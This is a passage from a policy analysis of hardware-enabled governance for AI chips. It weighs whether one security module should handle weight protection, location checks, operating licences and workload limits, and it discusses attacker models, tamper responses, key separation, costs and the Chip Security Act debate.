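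Sharing a module could also reduce the work of certification, because examiners would not have to start again with each chip maker. FIPS 140-3, an American standard for secure processors, has four levels of protection. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 scheme, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

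But those devices are much smaller and cooler than an AI chip that gives off 1,200 watts. A certificate for the module alone would not show that the enclosure around such a chip was secure. Each added job gives examiners more code to test and more reasons to repeat the tests after an update. A module that only checked firmware and signed reports would be easier to certify than one that also recognised forbidden training runs.

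### Forced security updates

Chip owners can normally postpone firmware updates, but the CNAS module would prevent them from doing so. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this with licences, each of which specifies the lowest firmware version the chip may run. If engineers find a flaw in version 5 and release version 6, the authority requires version 6 in every new licence. If licences last 30 days, all chips that enforce them must then update within 30 days or stop.

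The other jobs would also benefit, because a flaw that exposed device keys would endanger both weight protection and location checks, and even an honest operator might take months to install the fix. An isolated data centre could receive licences and updates through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, so no secrets could leave by that route.

However, those jobs already have milder ways to encourage updates, which don't need the power to stop the chip. A developer's key server can refuse to send the weights to a machine with old firmware, and a landmark can count old firmware as a failed location check. Forced updates add the most when the owner wants to keep the flaw to evade a rule.

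They also create a new dependency for buyers who only wanted weight protection, because their chips would stop if a licence or an acceptable update failed to arrive. Shorter licences spread fixes faster but give operators more work. One safeguard would be a permanent set of minimal rules that lets the chip run at reduced speed, but Petrie and Aarne warn that any security flaw in this fallback could not be fixed without the users' cooperation.

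Some flaws can't be fixed with an update. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, owners have to replace the hardware. If all four jobs shared one module, it would have to be replaced for all of them.

### Whether weight protection can pay for the rest

Few buyers want governance features, because a buyer gains little from a chip that can disable itself. But AI developers want better protection for their weights, and CNAS expects research on governance hardware to help provide it, since "much of the threat model is the same".

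If the argument holds, developers would pay for much of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne's research plan gives tamper-resistant hardware a lower priority than tamper evidence because they expect companies to develop the hardware anyway to protect weights. IFP is more pessimistic about flexHEG technology as a whole. It expects the market to underinvest, as it does in cybersecurity generally, and not to have the technology ready in time for the large data centres planned for the next few years.

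The evidence so far partly supports each side. Companies paid for Caliptra and Nvidia's confidential computing although no law required either. But Nvidia still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its products are meant to withstand, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have both published requests or designs for stronger protection. Demand for weight protection has led to defences against hostile software, but not yet to an AI chip that resists a skilled attacker with physical access.

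A developer worried about outsiders stealing its weights can also protect them more cheaply by hiring guards, installing cameras and choosing a data centre it trusts. These measures don't stop a chip's owner from removing a licence check, because the owner employs the guards. Research on enclosures and on resisting voltage attacks would help prevent both theft and the removal of licence checks, but a developer has no reason to pay for usage meters or off-switches.

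Bundling could even deter buyers from protection they would otherwise want. The Clipper chip, an encryption device from America's National Security Agency, was supposed to make its users more secure, but according to CNAS it contained a back door that let officials read private data. An AI developer might likewise refuse a module that protected its weights but also let an outside authority stop its chips, and foreign buyers would have more reason to distrust it.

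Nvidia's dispute with China shows how easily people confuse these functions. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia replied that the chips had no kill switches or back doors. Transformer points out that timed location checks need neither. If customers avoided the whole module because of its off-switch, they would lose the weight protection, and the manufacturer would lose the sales meant to pay for everything else.

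### Export permission as a reward

Governments could also create demand by letting companies sell secure chips more widely. CNAS calls this an "advance export market commitment". The idea comes from vaccine policy, where governments promise to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies future access to certain markets if they built specified security features. For example, it might relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or agree not to extend controls to new countries. The sales would repay the companies' research, so the government would not have to spend public money.

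In a later example from CNAS, the department could presume approval for chips with secure location verification and denial for chips without it when the destination is a country such as Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. The department could later add tamper-resistant licences and limits on high-speed communication.

The reward gives manufacturers a reason to include features that customers wouldn't buy for themselves, but its value depends on government policy. A company may not spend years developing a module if the next administration could withdraw the reward. The incentive is also weaker if companies can get permission to sell chips without the module. The Commerce Department's case-by-case review of sales to China already allows this for chips up to the H200's level.

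If the government required all four jobs before giving any reward, companies would earn nothing for adding location checks early. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* therefore suggests staged deadlines, because manufacturers could add timed location checks with little delay, while secure versions of some other mechanisms may need years of research.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

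The published estimates cover different amounts of work.

| Estimate | What it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months to 4 years | Developing an adequately hardened security module | Leading chip companies make a serious effort |
| 3.7 to 7.9 years | Building flexHEG into AI chips and displacing older ones from the most advanced AI development | A manufacturer is already working on it, and the stock of chips keeps growing fast |
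| 2 to 4 years | Deploying flexHEG through firmware or parts added to existing designs | Fitting it to current hardware proves straightforward |
| Under $1 million | Setting up software-only location checks and running them for several years | Several dozen landmarks are enough |

CNAS made the first estimate and thinks most of the effort would go into tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. The estimate covers only the time until the technology is ready. Adding the four years Ansari cites for widespread deployment gives a total of 5.5 to 8 years, close to the upper part of the flexHEG range.

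Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of two periods. The first is one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, which is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. The second is 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones, based on Epoch AI's data, in which Nvidia's installed computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips installed before the change would supply about 11 per cent (1/2.3^2.7) of the total after 2.7 years and about 4 per cent after 3.9 years.

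The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If the total grew only 1.5-fold a year, the old chips' share would take about five and a half years to fall to 11 per cent. Displacement makes old chips less useful for training the most advanced models, but a smuggler could keep using them for anything else.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that data-centre owners would consider a cost increase a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required the hardware, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly supported it. For a $1 billion data centre, these increases come to $10 million to $20 million, $50 million and $200 million. The figures don't predict what flexHEG would cost.

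Confidential computing reduces performance by 1 to 3 per cent in well-configured text generation, which is near the level that owners might accept voluntarily. But it reduces performance by at least 10 per cent in training, and making up for that takes about 11 per cent more chips. Protecting a whole training run would therefore exceed the 5 per cent level even without a guarantee processor or an enclosure.

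Software-only location checks cost far less. IAPS tentatively estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 36 servers over three years, the total is $270,000 to $810,000. IAPS later estimated at least $2.5 million a year, so a figure under $1 million now looks too low for a dedicated network.

Trade associations have argued that the technology is untested and needs years of review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund disagrees, saying that location checks need only a software update and that prototypes already work on H100 chips. Ansari considers software-based checks near-term engineering but thinks versions with strong tamper resistance still need research.

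That difference in readiness is the main argument against making one module do everything from the start. Location checks might take only months to introduce, but they could arrive four to eight years later if governments waited for the full flexHEG design. Even during the shortest wait, 3.7 years, smugglers would take more than 800,000 chips into China if they kept up their estimated pace of 2024 and 2025.

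The Chip Security Act, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it, avoids this problem by requiring location verification within 180 days and leaving harder features, such as tamper resistance and reduced performance, to a later study. Manufacturers could still share components, because the later features could use the same device key and firmware checks. But chips sold in the meantime would have only the physical protection they left the factory with. Firmware can't add an enclosure, so a later rule requiring one would apply only to new chips unless owners fitted sealed boxes around old ones.

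## Where the four jobs make conflicting demands

For AI developers to pay for hardware that also enforces export rules, the same defences must both protect model weights and enforce those rules. CNAS argues that they largely would, because an insider at an American AI company and a foreign buyer of smuggled chips both have physical access to the hardware. But only the buyer owns the hardware, and the buyer wants to keep thousands of chips running, while the insider wants to copy the weights.

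### Who the attacker is

In security research, an adversary is anyone who tries to defeat a protection, including an ordinary company avoiding a rule. When a developer keeps its weights in its own data centre, the adversaries are outside thieves and disloyal employees. The developer owns the chips, so the module should serve the owner's interests. For location checks, licences and workload limits, the main adversary is the owner, and the module has to keep working even when the owner wants it to fail.

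| Job | Main attackers | Chip owner's role | Chips the attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection in the developer's own data centre | Outside thieves, disloyal employees | Defender | One that holds the weights |
| Weight protection on rented chips | The operator and its staff, outside thieves | Suspect | One that holds the weights |
| Location verification | Smugglers, owners who resell chips illegally | Suspect | Each chip they want to hide |
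| Operating licence | Smugglers, thieves, owners who break export terms | Suspect | Each chip they want to use |
| Workload limit | AI developers, governments | Suspect | Usually thousands, but perhaps only one |

Petrie and Aarne consider how much effort different owners might put into tampering. A company evading a domestic rule would probably involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them could report it, although dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's cheating on emissions tests. If inspectors made random visits, the company could tamper only in ways that were hard to detect, or with a few chips that it could plausibly report as lost. A government secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists. It might also have helped design the hardware, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can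 defeat. A government that broke the treaty openly could use thousands of experts.

In CNAS's terms, the company and the secretive government are covert adversaries, and the government that openly breaks the treaty is an open adversary. A reputable cloud company hosting another firm's weights may belong in the mildest setting, where attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. O'Gara and colleagues also use this setting.

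The same person can be a covert adversary for one job and an open adversary for another. A smuggler who fakes a location report has to avoid discovery, because the fake is useless once the authorities know about it. A smuggler who has removed a licence check has less to fear, since the chip will keep running even if someone finds out. A thief can also tolerate discovery once the weights are off site. Tamper evidence is therefore useful for location checks but comes too late for weights, which need a response that acts before the thief can read them.

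When a developer's weights run on chips that another company owns, weight protection, like the regulator's controls, has to guard against the owner. An owner who got through the enclosure might copy the weights, extract the device key or disable the licence check, so one enclosure would serve both the developer and the regulator. The case for sharing is strongest in this setting and weakest in a developer's own data centre, where the developer would have to accept restrictions on itself in return for protection that guards could partly provide. Yet regulators would most want workload limits there if that is where the largest training runs take place.

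### One chip or thousands

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Petrie and Aarne point out that breaking a single device might be enough to steal them, while evading licences might mean altering thousands or millions of devices.

The same enclosure can protect the licence very well and the weights badly. Suppose attacking a chip costs $100,000, takes a day and succeeds one time in ten, and a failed attack ruins the chip. A thief could expect to obtain the weights after about ten attempts, for $1 million, which is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to train the model. A smuggler who attacked 2,400 chips would spend $240 million to end up with about 240 working chips, and would need more than six years with one set of equipment.

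Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough if defeating it costs most attackers more than they gain. Each successful attack on licensing gains the attacker one more usable chip, while a successful attack on weight protection gains them the whole model. A module hardened only enough for licensing would therefore leave valuable weights exposed, and one hardened enough to protect the weights would cost more than licensing alone could justify. This comparison holds only for physical attacks, since a single software flaw could let attackers bypass licensing on every chip.

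The difference in scale also affects whether chips should all have the same design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of chips. This would limit how many chips a smuggler could free from their licences. But a developer that spread its weights across several designs would let a thief attack the weakest one, so the developer might do better to use only the design it trusted most.

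As with licences, compromising one chip normally does little to defeat a workload limit, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. But one compromised chip could do far more damage if others relied on its records. Petrie and Aarne warn that, because all the permitted recipients of a flexHEG chip's data hold the same session key, an attacker who took over one recipient could read the sender's messages or forge new ones in the sender's name. A compromised interlock might also send a half-trained model to freshly restarted chips with a false history, so that the operation count began again near zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key. This would expose messages forged in the sender's name, but not a false history that the compromised interlock signed itself.

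### Hidden memory and the need to monitor it

Confidential computing hides from outsiders the chip activity that a workload monitor must observe. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described how Nvidia blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. That block was still in place late that year. NVIDIA's operations guide for Secure AI (2025) listed GPUDirect RDMA, which gives network cards and other devices direct access to GPU memory, as unsupported. Nvidia may lift the restriction to speed up networking between servers, but it could allow approved network cards and still exclude a regulator's monitor.

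According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. It disables a common debugging connection and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. A special development mode turns the counters back on, but using it for monitoring would reopen the leak Nvidia closed.

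The same problem arises if the monitor is moved to the chip's network connection. On Blackwell, confidential mode encrypts traffic to the host processor and to other GPUs, so a monitor outside the chip would receive only encrypted data. To read it, the monitor would need the session keys or would have to take over the encryption from the GPU, as in Petrie and Aarne's design. Either way, Nvidia would have to change how confidential mode works.

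The usual proposal is to let a guarantee processor read the data inside the protected area and release only a signed answer, such as flexHEG's certificate that a model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The owner could then decide whether to share that answer. In a similar arrangement that CNAS describes, a tamper-resistant meter sends its readings to the chip's protected environment, which signs a claim about them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP, a protocol that extends a protected environment to attached devices, such as GPUs, once they have established trust. A separate guarantee processor might be able to join in the same way.

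This would keep the weights away from the regulator, but the developer would have to trust another processor with access to them. A flaw in the guarantee processor could expose the weights even if the GPU's own protection worked.

A series of signed yes-or-no answers can also reveal a developer's total computation fairly precisely. If a regulator could keep asking whether the total was above a number of its choice, each answer could halve the remaining range. Twenty answers would narrow a total between zero and 10²⁶ operations to within about 10²⁰, or one part in a million of the original range. The developer therefore needs a limit on which questions the regulator may ask and how often, and that limit has to stay in force when the rules are updated.

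The flexHEG prototype that measures power use avoids reading memory. But power use is a side channel, and high-resolution readings would be as useful to a spy as to the monitor, so the sensor and its raw data would need protection too.

### What the module does when it detects tampering

When the module detects tampering, protecting the weights calls for erasing them and the keys immediately, while enforcing a licence or workload limit calls for permanently disabling the chip.

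Erasing temporary keys causes an honest owner little trouble. The developer can send the weights again once the chip passes its checks, and a well-designed loader can restore a medium-sized model in seconds. Nvidia's confidential mode already works somewhat like this. If the driver closes its session with the GPU, the session keys disappear, and Nvidia says the GPU won't begin another session until a reset has wiped it. An administrator who accidentally marks an attested GPU as not ready has to reset the whole virtual machine.

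Losing a permanent key is more serious. A chip that erased its device key could no longer prove its identity or location, so it would fail location checks and developers would refuse to send it weights. It could still do other work, so erasing the key would hurt an honest cloud company more than a smuggler. O'Gara and colleagues describe erasing a key that the GPU needs to start. That would stop the smuggler too, but a false alarm would leave an honest owner with an unusable chip.

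Even rare false alarms add up in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century on average, 100,000 chips would produce 1,000 a year, or about three a day. If the response only erased temporary keys, three more interruptions a day might be tolerable, since Meta's Llama 3 run had nearly nine a day on 16,000 chips. But if it destroyed the chip, the owner would lose 1 per cent of the fleet every year. A cooling failure could also set off many alarms at once, since the sensors Petrie and Aarne propose include ones for sudden temperature changes.

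Somebody could also trigger the response on purpose. Nvidia's confidential computing doesn't try to prevent denial of service. A hostile operator can cut the power, but the chips work again afterwards. If the chips had a self-destruct mechanism, a disgruntled technician could ruin expensive hardware by setting it off with a drill, or perhaps a heater.

One proposed alternative derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. Damaging the mesh changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt data encrypted with the original key. This works without a battery, even while the chip is in transit. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. The enclosure would therefore also need active sensors.

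The method is also better at protecting secrets than at enforcing rules. To stop a stolen chip from working, the key has to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock every chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

A shared module could respond in stages, erasing temporary keys at every alarm and then locking the chip until the signing authority released it. An honest owner would have to wait for an inspector, while a smuggler would be left with a locked chip. This would work only if the lock survived the attack that triggered it. Otherwise the attacker could use the pause to finish removing the restriction and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer immediate, permanent disablement for enforcement, but some honest owners would then lose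 their chips.

### Isolated networks

Cutting a data centre off from the internet makes weights much harder to steal, and O'Gara and colleagues report that many leading developers want to do this. The other jobs need some contact with the outside, but some of their messages can be delayed longer than others.

A delay of days is acceptable for licences, so an employee can carry them in by hand, although the outgoing nonces could conceal stolen data. Some attestation can also happen locally. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia supports checks on isolated networks, using a stored list of the chips' public keys. If several countries shared the system, each could monitor the factory and publish its own list, and outsiders could compare the lists. But a stored list goes out of date. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the isolated site would keep accepting it until somebody brought in an update.

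Location checks that time a chip's reply conflict with isolation, because they don't work if a courier carries the reply. A reply that took an hour to arrive would show only that the chip was within 540 million km. O'Gara and colleagues leave this conflict as an open question.

A low-bandwidth connection might be a compromise. CNAS suggests limiting how fast data can travel between machines that hold weights and the outside world, and a location check needs very little data. If each of 100,000 chips sent one kilobyte a day, they would send 100 megabytes in total. Even if a thief hid stolen data in every byte, copying a 59-gibibyte model would take about 21 months. But the limit wouldn't protect the decryption key. A typical key is 32 bytes and would fit in a single reply, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only the key to decrypt them.

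A trusted landmark inside the isolated network could time the replies without any outside connection, and an inspector could collect the signed results. But someone would have to check that the landmark hadn't been moved along with the chips, and if inspectors have to visit anyway, they could count the chips instead.

Export officials mainly need to locate chips that have gone abroad, so a developer's isolated training centre in the United States could be exempt from routine location checks. The conflict is harder to resolve at isolated sites in other countries, including those of foreign governments and armed forces.

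### An American developer's weights on rented chips abroad

Suppose an American developer rents 10,000 chips from a cloud company in southern Malaysia to answer customers' questions. The developer wants to keep its weights secret from the cloud company. The Commerce Department wants to know that the chips stay out of China. The cloud company owns the hardware and has physical access to it, so both the developer and the department have reason to distrust it.

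NVIDIA recommends confidential computing for a similar situation, in which other people have privileged access to the machines. The developer's key server could also require a recent location check, which a chip would pass by answering a landmark in Singapore in less than about 13 milliseconds. If someone moved the chip to China, it would fail the check, the developer would withhold the decryption key and the department could refuse the next licence. The three jobs would reinforce one another and share the device key and the firmware checks.

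Isolation causes little trouble here, because the chips need an internet connection to serve customers anyway. Secrecy and monitoring don't have to conflict either if the department only limits how many chips can work together. A 72-chip rack can serve many models, and the module can enforce the limit without reading memory. Secrecy and monitoring would conflict again if the developer wanted to train on all 10,000 chips, because the department would then want to check the developer's work as well as the cloud company's conduct.

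The developer and the department would still disagree about how much security is enough. Suppose the cloud company's staff had a one in 10,000 chance of defeating each of 10,000 chips, independently of the others. On average they would defeat one. The department could ignore the loss of a single chip, but the developer would face a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) that at least one chip had leaked the weights.

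The developer, the department and the cloud company would also disagree about how the module should respond to a tamper alarm. Suppose a technician damaged a rack's enclosure while replacing a cooling hose. The developer would want all 72 chips to erase its weights immediately, since it could reload them on another rack. The department might want the chips to stay locked until an inspector had confirmed that nobody had removed the licence check. The cloud company would want the chips back in service that afternoon. If the module had destroyed them to protect the developer's model, the cloud company would have to replace all 72.

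## How sharing changes what an attacker can gain

In the Malaysian example, the developer's key server, the landmark in Singapore and the department's licence server would all rely on the same module in each chip. Anyone who broke that module could gain several things from one attack.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that breaking a module costs $1 million and defeating each of the four jobs is worth $400,000. An attacker would lose money by breaking a module that did only one job, but could spend $1 million to gain $1.6 million if one module did all four. Few attackers could use all four gains themselves. A smuggler who wants working chips, for example, may have no use for a developer's weights, but could sell an extracted device key to someone who wants them.

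### How far one fault spreads

| What the attacker obtains | Jobs at risk | Chips at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's device key | Weight protection, location verification, workload limits | One, unless other chips rely on its reports |
| The firmware-signing key | All four | Every chip of that design that the attacker can reach |
| A bug in code that the jobs share | All four | Every chip running that version |
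| Control of the licence server | Operating licences and anything tied to them | Every chip that the server licenses |

An attacker who has a chip's device key can make another machine pass as that chip and use it to obtain the key to a developer's weights, fake a location or sign false statements about its work. Only the basic operating licence would remain secure, because it doesn't depend on the device key. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate once it learns of the leak, but the weights may already have been stolen. The danger is practical, since researchers with physical access broke widely used secure hardware in 2025.

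A stolen firmware-signing key is worse. Licences and workload limits would fail immediately, because the chip enforces them itself and forged firmware could leave out the checks. For the other two jobs, a key server or landmark can still detect the forged firmware's hash in the attestation report and reject the chip. But this check also fails if the forged firmware controls the part of the chip that measures the rest or holds the device key.

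A bug in shared code can have the same effect without theft, and the module's privileged position makes such a bug hard to notice. Bellemare quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who worries that criminals could exploit a designer's mistake to run code that the computer's owner can't detect, inspect or stop.

Someone who broke into the licence server could approve smuggled chips, but couldn't read weights or forge a chip's location. They could do more damage if the licences also had other functions. In the design where each licence sets the lowest firmware version a chip may run, the intruder could leave that minimum at a version with a known flaw, which would weaken all four of the module's jobs.

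### Using enforcement for sabotage

These attacks defeat a protection. An attacker could also use an enforcement function that works as designed against honest owners. A smuggler wants to keep chips running without permission, whereas a hostile government or an extortionist might want to shut down chips that are permitted to run.

An attacker who wants to shut chips down could do so through operating licences or enforced workload limits, but would gain little from weight protection or basic location checks, which can't stop a chip. If licence renewal depended on a location check, attacking the landmarks used for that check could also shut chips down.

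Hardening the module doesn't remove this danger and can make recovery more difficult. If a smuggler can't remove the licence check, neither can a hospital or power company whose chips have stopped because of an attack on the licence server. An emergency override would help honest owners, but smugglers would use it too.

The type of switch affects how quickly an attacker can disable chips. An attacker who blocks licence renewals has to wait for the current licences to expire, which gives the authority time to respond. An attacker who can send an off signal could stop every connected chip within minutes. Permanent disablement is the most dangerous function to expose to software, because restoring the server wouldn't restore the chips. A designer could let only physical sensors trigger it, so that no outside message could destroy a fleet.

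Sensors involve a similar tradeoff. To avoid a single point of failure, Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently. This would make the response harder for an attacker to block, but a saboteur would need to set off only one sensor to trigger it.

### Two calculations

All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose each module has a 10 per cent chance of failing during its working life. If one module does all four jobs, all four fail together 10 per cent of the time. If each job has its own module and the failures are independent, then

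- the chance of losing at least one job is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent;
- the chance of losing all four is 0.1⁴ = 0.01 per cent.

The average number of jobs lost is 0.4 and the risk to the weights is 10 per cent, whether the jobs share a module or have separate ones. Separate modules make small losses more common and total losses very rare. This doesn't help a developer who cares only about its weights, but it helps a regulator a great deal if one job backs up another. For example, a smuggler who needed to defeat both the location check and the licence would succeed 10 per cent of the time with a shared module and 1 per cent with separate ones.

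Real modules wouldn't fail independently. If one company made all four, they would probably share start-up code, a signing key and a factory. Bellemare says users of today's secure hardware have to trust that the design is sound, that the factory followed it, that nobody learned the root secret during manufacture or can easily extract it later, that computations don't leak data, and that nobody can forge attestations. If any of these assumptions is false, four modules from one company could fail together.

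The first calculation also ignores the code that each extra job adds. Suppose instead that the common base, which includes secure boot and key storage, fails with a probability of 5 per cent, and that each job's own code fails with a probability of 3 per cent. If weight protection is the only job, the risk to the weights is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 7.9 per cent.

If the module does all four jobs and a fault in any of them exposes the weights, the risk doubles to

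1 − 0.95 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 15.9 per cent.

Now suppose the module keeps the jobs apart well enough that only a tenth of faults in the other three reach the weights. Each of those jobs then adds a risk of 0.3 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and the total is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.997³ ≈ 8.7 per cent.

Isolation inside the shared module removes 7.2 percentage points of risk. Giving weight protection its own module would remove only another 0.8. If the money saved by sharing halved the base's risk to 2.5 per cent, the shared module's risk would be 6.3 per cent, lower than the dedicated module's. Isolation adds complexity, which could raise the base's risk, but in this example it would be worth having unless that risk rose from 5 to more than 12.5 per cent.

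With these numbers, isolation inside the module matters more than the number of modules. But isolation can't help when the base fails, and that would still defeat all four jobs 5 per cent of the time.

### Separate keys for each job

The cheapest form of isolation is to stop using one key for everything. When the chip starts, it can calculate a key for each job j from the device key D:

kⱼ = F(D, j, hⱼ)

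Here hⱼ is the hash of the job's code, and F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A thief who obtained the location key could fake the chip's location but couldn't recover D or calculate the key that protects weights. The manufacturer could also revoke the location key without cutting the chip off from developers' key servers.

Separate keys mostly add administrative work. A million chips would need four million certified keys instead of one million, and verifiers would have to check which job each key belonged to. Separate keys also do not protect against someone who extracts D itself.

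The same principle applies to keys held outside the chip. If the manufacturer signs firmware with one key and the licensing authority signs licences with another, a thief with the licence key can't install new firmware. But each extra key needs its own guards and backups, and choosing who holds it is both a political and a technical decision.

### IBM's secure coprocessor

IBM faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it built a small protected computer on a card that plugged into an ordinary machine. Smith and Weingart explain in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1998) that the card's security code, operating system and application might come from different, "mutually suspicious authorities". Only the authority responsible for a layer of software, or a designated superior, could load code into that layer.

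The designers assumed that any rewritable software might behave as badly as possible, so they gave a separate microcontroller control of the most sensitive memory. This microcontroller stores a number called the trust ratchet. Resetting the whole device sets the number to 0 and starts the permanent code. Each layer raises the number before it starts the next, so the rewritable security code runs at 1, the operating system starts at 2, and the application runs at 3 or 4. Only another full reset can lower the number.

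The most important secrets are in numbered pages of memory. Code can read page P only while the ratchet is at P or below. A faulty application running with the ratchet at 4 therefore can't read the device's private key in a page numbered below 4, even if the application has taken over the main processor. The microcontroller also prevents later layers from rewriting earlier ones.

Smith and Weingart show why this matters with an example in which researchers find a hole in the operating system months after release. The company sends out a patch, and each device signs a receipt once it has installed the patch. The company can trust these receipts because the ratchet has kept the signing key out of reach. Without the ratchet, an attacker might already have used the hole to steal the key, so a receipt would not prove that the device had installed the patch.

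An AI chip's module could use a ratchet to hide the device key once it had calculated a separate key for each job. This would protect the base from the jobs, but a ratchet only separates code that runs in sequence, so it wouldn't protect the four jobs from one another as they ran side by side. IBM's first product supported only one application, and Smith and Weingart were still considering how to run several potentially malicious ones. A module with four jobs would also need a separate area of memory or small processor core for each, which takes up more of the chip and makes it harder to test.

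IBM's card was larger and more expensive than a chip card, and its physical protection was inconvenient. IBM installed the secrets at the factory, so the card had to stay within a safe temperature range during shipping and storage. Cold or a badly handled battery change could erase the secrets. The designers worked out a way to revive an erased card, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it because nobody could reliably tell a card that had erased itself by accident from one that an attacker had rebuilt.

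### Several processors that vote

A ratchet doesn't help if the manufacturer has hidden a back door in the processor. Petrie and Aarne propose a majority vote for flexHEG that would address this. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and compare the results, much as safety-critical machines do to catch accidental faults.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each processor. The rule for combining the processors' votes determines what the attacker can do.

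| Rule for letting the chip work | Chance that the attacker can permit forbidden work | Chance that the attacker can block permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Majority voting among the three processors reduces the risks of both cheating and sabotage. Requiring all three to agree makes cheating very difficult, but lets a saboteur stop the chip by compromising any one of them. Petrie and Aarne warn that even under majority voting, adding manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. A processor physically connected to the chip might be able to disrupt it without controlling a majority.

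Having three processors vote protects the module's decisions, but it doesn't keep the weights secret. If all three can read the weights, an attacker needs to control only one to steal them, and the chance of controlling at least one is also 27.1 per cent. Voting doesn't protect against a bug in the rules either, because all three processors run the same instructions. The owner would have to pay for three processors, the circuits that compare them and inspections of three supply chains. That expense might be reasonable for enforcing a treaty between governments that distrust each other's manufacturers, but voting is a poor way to protect weights.

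### Small, open code

Isolation can't make up for a failure of the base, so designers have good reason to keep the base's code small and publish it. Bellemare notes that an open design might contain fewer bugs over time because more people examine it. Some code is small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security logic on its chips' small processors. However, a proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

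A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. If someone had altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors who scanned 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the scan never missed an alteration. If opening a chip ruins it, inspecting small separate processors is much cheaper than inspecting whole AI chips.

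Designers could also build the guarantee processor from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Auditors can inspect the configuration, and the chips' regular physical structure may make hidden changes easier to find. These chips are usually slower and less efficient than single-purpose chips, which would matter if the guarantee processor had to encrypt all of an AI chip's traffic.

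Keeping the base small also limits its functions. Software that recognises forbidden training runs will be large and change often, so it belongs outside the base, with no direct access to the device key or the controls for other jobs. The jobs would exchange data only through narrow, checked channels, so designers would have to give up some speed and convenience.

### The dispute over location features

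Proposals to require location features have already led to a public dispute about new vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, objects that the advanced chips would also be in sensitive government, military and business systems. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where those chips were, or use it to disable them. Older chips could keep their flaws after the rules and technology had changed.

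The Center compares the proposals with the Clipper chip, which the government introduced in 1993 and repeatedly called secure. The next year, a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the feature that gave officials access. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the software for timed location checks would run separately from the chip's main work, as temperature monitoring does, and couldn't slow the chip, stop it or read its data. The Fund expects no new hardware vulnerabilities because the software update would build on attestation that chips already have. It also rejects the comparison to the Clipper chip because a location check would confirm only a chip's approximate region and give nobody access to private communications.

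The Fund is mostly right about a timed location check on its own. The module signs a random number, as it already does for attestation, and a flaw in the check's logic would produce a wrong location, not a shutdown. But new firmware can add vulnerabilities even if the hardware stays the same, especially if it handles messages from outside the data centre. In the invented example above, adding one well-isolated job to weight protection would raise the risk to the weights slightly, from 7.9 to 8.1 per cent.

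The two groups also disagree about privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chip companies already collect more revealing data from their customers, such as power use that could show when a developer is training a model. This argument is reasonable for a commercial cloud that shares such data, but not for a military site that shares nothing. A list of every chip's location would be valuable to a spy, even if each location was accurate only to about 50 miles (80 km).

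The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is right that operating licences, off-switches and enforced workload limits create a way to disable chips. It warns that people could die if chips in health care or critical infrastructure stopped without a working backup. Its claim that attackers could make all American-made semiconductors useless goes too far, because the proposals cover only advanced chips and computers. The Clipper comparison best fits a workload monitor, which needs access to a developer's private work even if it only reports on workloads. A flaw in the monitor could expose that work.

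A shared module would weaken the Fund's defence of location checks, which assumes that the location software cannot reach an off-switch. If one module did all four jobs without isolating them well, an attacker might get in through the location code and reach the licence check, which is close to what the Center fears.

### Signature algorithms that can't be replaced

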